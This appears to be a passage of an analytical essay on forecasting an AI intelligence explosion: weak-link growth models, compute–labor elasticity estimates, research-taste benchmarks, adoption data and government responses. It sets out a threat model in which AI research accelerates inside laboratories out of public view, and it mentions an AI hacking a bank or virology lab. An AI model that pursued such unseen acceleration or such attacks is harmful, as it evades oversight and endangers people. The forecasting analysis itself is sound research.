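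Charles Jones's 1995 equation appears in most takeoff models, and he is a leading advocate of applying this idea to AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but nobody who uses one is 100 million times more productive.

The arithmetic depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, a scarce input limits how much the others can add to output. If output needs many equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5 between them, and AI does a share α of them in unlimited amounts while people do the rest as before, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − α). Unlimited amounts of something that makes up 2% of the economy raise output by only about 2%. Automating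 half of all tasks doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. (If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the factors are 4, 100 and 10,000.) Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, which is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

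Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to key sectors of the American economy. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, so the economy gains each time a task passes from people to machines. The model's projections for AI vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones expects.

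The same weak-links model can therefore produce either a barely visible effect or the fastest growth in history. The argument shows that growth stays modest as long as people still do important tasks. It doesn't tell us how long that will be, and history may be a poor guide.

Models that begin with fully automated research, such as Ord's, have no weak links by assumption. Davidson's 2023 model, GATE and Tadepalli's model include them, with elasticities below 1. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. At recent rates, three doublings take one to two years and would leave people with about 7% of that work. But the 60% comes from 96 tasks that METR timed, and the plausible range runs from 30 to 73%. The method also measures a task's difficulty only by its length, and a short task could still be a weak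 link. For example, an experienced researcher may need only a minute to see that a result looks wrong.

Weak links would slow growth but wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. Jones points out that damaging one link can cause severe losses, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm by hacking a bank or a virology lab.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research also needs computing power to test ideas. If AI supplies unlimited research labor but the number of chips stays the same, the pace of experiments could limit progress. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit, and so does the simple equation in which AI does all the research.

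Let K be computing power for experiments, L research labor and σ the elasticity of substitution between them. With equal weights, research output is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Start with K, L and F all equal to 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the term with L shrinks to zero, and output can't exceed

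$$F_{\max} = 2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Research labor | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.83 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, AI labor can at most double the pace of research. With 0.83 (exactly five sixths in the middle column), the cap is 32 times, enough to fit several decades of progress at today's pace into about a year, though only with an enormous amount of labor.

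Doubling a laboratory's staff would produce almost the same result in all three columns. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Such a survey would be cheap, but the answers would have to be accurate to within about 5% to distinguish a cap of 2 from a cap of 32. Managers would have to imagine the effect of a hundredfold increase, because nobody has experienced one.

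Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power in AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that can replace people with computers should buy more computing per employee, and the size of this shift gives the elasticity. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that labor and computing power replace each other easily and that limited computing power would not cap research progress.

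They then counted experiments instead of computing power. If researchers can learn what they need only from training runs close to the size of the best current models, their progress depends on how many such runs they can afford. This specification gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

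The two results disagree because, relative to wages, the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-size experiment rose. As calculations became much cheaper, laboratories used far more of them per employee, which looks like substitution of computing for labor. But frontier models grew so fast that a full-size run still became more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as buyers do when the price of something rises and they can't easily replace it.

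Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to work other than final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu could not check whether it did. A constant ratio also fixes the number of frontier-size experiments each laboratory could run, which left almost no variation for estimating the second specification. If the first specification were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. When Whitfill and Wu measured the price of computing differently, the estimate of 2.58 also fell below 1, to 0.89.

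Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a takeoff driven by software alone can accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a fixed human staff would also keep speeding up. They find this condition fairly implausible. Progress could still accelerate temporarily, up to the cap.

Epoch AI argued that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy and that this should inform guesses about AI. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* disputes the conclusion. One good reason to doubt the analogy with factories is that economists estimate their elasticities from modest changes in labor and equipment, which the table shows reveal little about large changes. A very low elasticity would also make laboratories' past spending on computers look odd. The cap applies to both inputs, so with σ at 0.5, a laboratory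 with a fixed staff could at most double its output, however many computers it bought. Yet computing power for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred million times since 2012, far more than the number of researchers, and laboratories keep paying for more.

### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill using eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two per problem. Matching the best expert's score with half as much computing for experiments counts as being twice as efficient. To isolate the choice of experiments, the same coding agent ran them for all the AI models.

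Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model from autumn 2026, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If experiments are the bottleneck, greater efficiency has the same effect as more chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 2.3-fold gain would raise the cap on research output from 2 to 4.6 times its starting level.

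The trend is much less certain than the level. The 95% range for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so another year at this pace could bring a gain of anywhere from fivefold to 130-fold. The trend is also less than a year old. The models' final scores showed no similar speed-up.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) is much less flattering. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

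These results are compatible, because TasteVal supplies the problem and a score to improve, while much of Epoch's work consists of deciding what is worth finding out. Other tests of that second skill also favor people. Anthropic published a benchmark called TASTE in August 2026, made up of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. Human researchers agreed with its labels 77% of the time, Claude Fable 5 managed 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared over 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. (This test would also mark down a brilliant idea that no human had.)

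AI models may already be better than human researchers at narrower decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. So AI seems to get more out of scarce computing power on well-defined problems, but people still choose most of the problems.

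### The data behind r

Few researchers have tried to estimate r, the return to research effort, and some of the data come from fields other than language models. Tadepalli collects these estimates:

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% longer |
| Cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% shorter |
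| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% shorter |

(The last column assumes that AI does all the research, that computing power is fixed and that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.) Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that fully automated research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. These percentages are necessarily judgments, because r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6.

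Tadepalli acknowledges weaknesses in the inputs. The estimate of growth in research effort uses staff numbers since late 2022, while the main estimate of efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. If staff grew at a different rate in that shorter period, the ratio is wrong. Errors like this could make r too high or too low, so they widen the range of possible takeoffs without making a fast one more or less likely.

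Another problem with the efficiency data would lead most takeoff models to overestimate progress on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The other changes gave a gain of only 2.6 times, or about 9% a year. Most takeoff models multiply efficiency by computing power as if the two were separate, but if computing power stopped growing, laboratories might run out of improvements that work at the scale available to them.

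Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found improvements for large models because computing power kept growing and nobody had a reason to look for other kinds. If chips became scarce, researchers might find more improvements that work at a fixed scale, though nobody has tested this.

AI forecasting as a whole has a similar shortage of evidence. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the field lacks independent checks of influential models and has too few forecasts with known outcomes.

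### Slow adoption by firms

Davidson measures takeoff by the work that AI could automate, but firms may take years to automate it. In December 2026 Fortune reported, from Census Bureau figures, that a quarter of American businesses use AI, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit at all, no more than before. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

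These figures count strongly against explosive growth of world output in the next few years. They say much less about AI research, because a laboratory doesn't have to persuade anyone else to use its model. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but they do show that the engineers adopted the tools.)

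Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" abilities that improve AI from "broad" ones that raise economic output. In their model, narrow abilities can accelerate without broad ones. Slow adoption would still slow AI improvement indirectly, by limiting the revenue that pays for chips. For now this limit is weak, because investors provide most of the money and can spend it years before customers arrive.

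### Governments, laboratories and the public

The equations in these models leave out government intervention, although the story in *AI 2027* includes it. Governments did intervene in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the executive order behind the government's testing program disclaims any licensing requirement.

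Laboratories may also hold back voluntarily. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted training to stop. Public opposition has been more effective at stopping data centers than software. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

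This resembles the way people's caution held COVID-19 deaths near a plateau. More capable AI alarms more people, and their reaction slows the next step. But people could see the death count every day, while they can't see what a laboratory's internal model can do. Axios reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. A company that delays a release loses revenue, but it can keep using the model for its own research and doesn't need chips to serve it to customers. Restrictions on releases might therefore slow the economic effects of AI while hardly slowing AI research. Limits on training, internal use or data centers would slow research more.

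Governments could also speed up a takeoff, for example by paying for chips if they fear that a rival is ahead. A modeler can't estimate the net effect of these responses from past data, because nobody has seen how governments behave during a takeoff. RAND's report lists reflexivity among the limits of current methods.

### Chips, power and physical tests

AI can copy software in seconds, but chips need factories and data centers need electricity. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Money is limited too. If the world spent $500 billion a year on AI computing and raised this 2.5-fold every year, it would be spending about $49 trillion a year after five years, more than 40% of today's world output. Unless AI makes the economy grow very fast, spending growth has to slow well before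 then.

A slowdown in chips would affect progress even if software kept improving. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for only 46% of the growth in AI's time horizons, and more computing power for the rest. Models of a software explosion deliberately assume no growth in computing power. Davidson and his coauthors also model AI speeding up chip design and production, but it is unclear how quickly factories and power lines can respond to better designs.

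Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer, simulates a related limit in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk assumes that a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which hypothesis to test but can't run the test faster. If each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs 902 units of time to finish in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. In the digital case, adding ten steps that require authorization cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

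The simulation's results mostly follow from its assumptions. A real AI might replace some physical tests with calculations, run many tests at once or invent faster ones. But the simulation's distinction between digital and physical work is useful, because software research is digital, unlike most of the economy. Luuk accepts that digital work can move much faster.

### What economists may miss

Economists who stress bottlenecks are outsiders to machine learning, and they too may be missing mechanisms specific to the field they are modeling. The pace of past automation reflects the fact that people had to design machines for one task after another. A general AI model improves at many tasks at once, and a laboratory can copy it as soon as it is trained. Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks to be automated are, on average, those with the highest labor costs. AI researchers have reason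 to ask whether future automation will follow this order.

Models of automation also tend to treat a machine as a cheaper way to do what people already do. But AI could become better than the best researcher at choosing what to study. Tadepalli's model would count this only as greater efficiency on that task, and Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. The AI Futures Project's forecasts give this possibility a large role. TasteVal suggests that superhuman taste is plausible for experiments, and Epoch's tests suggest that AI doesn't yet have it for research as a whole.

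Knowing their own field doesn't make AI researchers reliable judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. That result is old by the field's standards, but it supports Cunningham and colleagues' doubts about the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

The omissions affect AI research and the wider economy differently:

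| Mechanism | Effect on AI research | Effect on world output |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can't yet do | Slower until the last ones go | Much slower |
| Computing power for experiments | Slower if σ is below 1 | Slower, indirectly |
| Software gains that need larger scale | Slower if chips are scarce | Slower, indirectly |
| Better choice of experiments | Faster | Faster, indirectly |
| Judgment better than any researcher's | Much faster | Faster |
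| Poor data on r | Wider range | Wider range |
| Slow adoption by firms | Little effect at first | Much slower |
| Government and laboratory responses | Uncertain, probably slower | Probably slower |
| Chips, power and physical tests | Slower after early software gains | Slower |

The mechanisms that would speed a takeoff operate almost entirely inside AI laboratories, while several of the strongest constraints are in the rest of the economy. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply for a year or more while growth figures and business surveys hardly changed. People who watched only those measures would conclude that the economists had been right, and they might discover their mistake very late.
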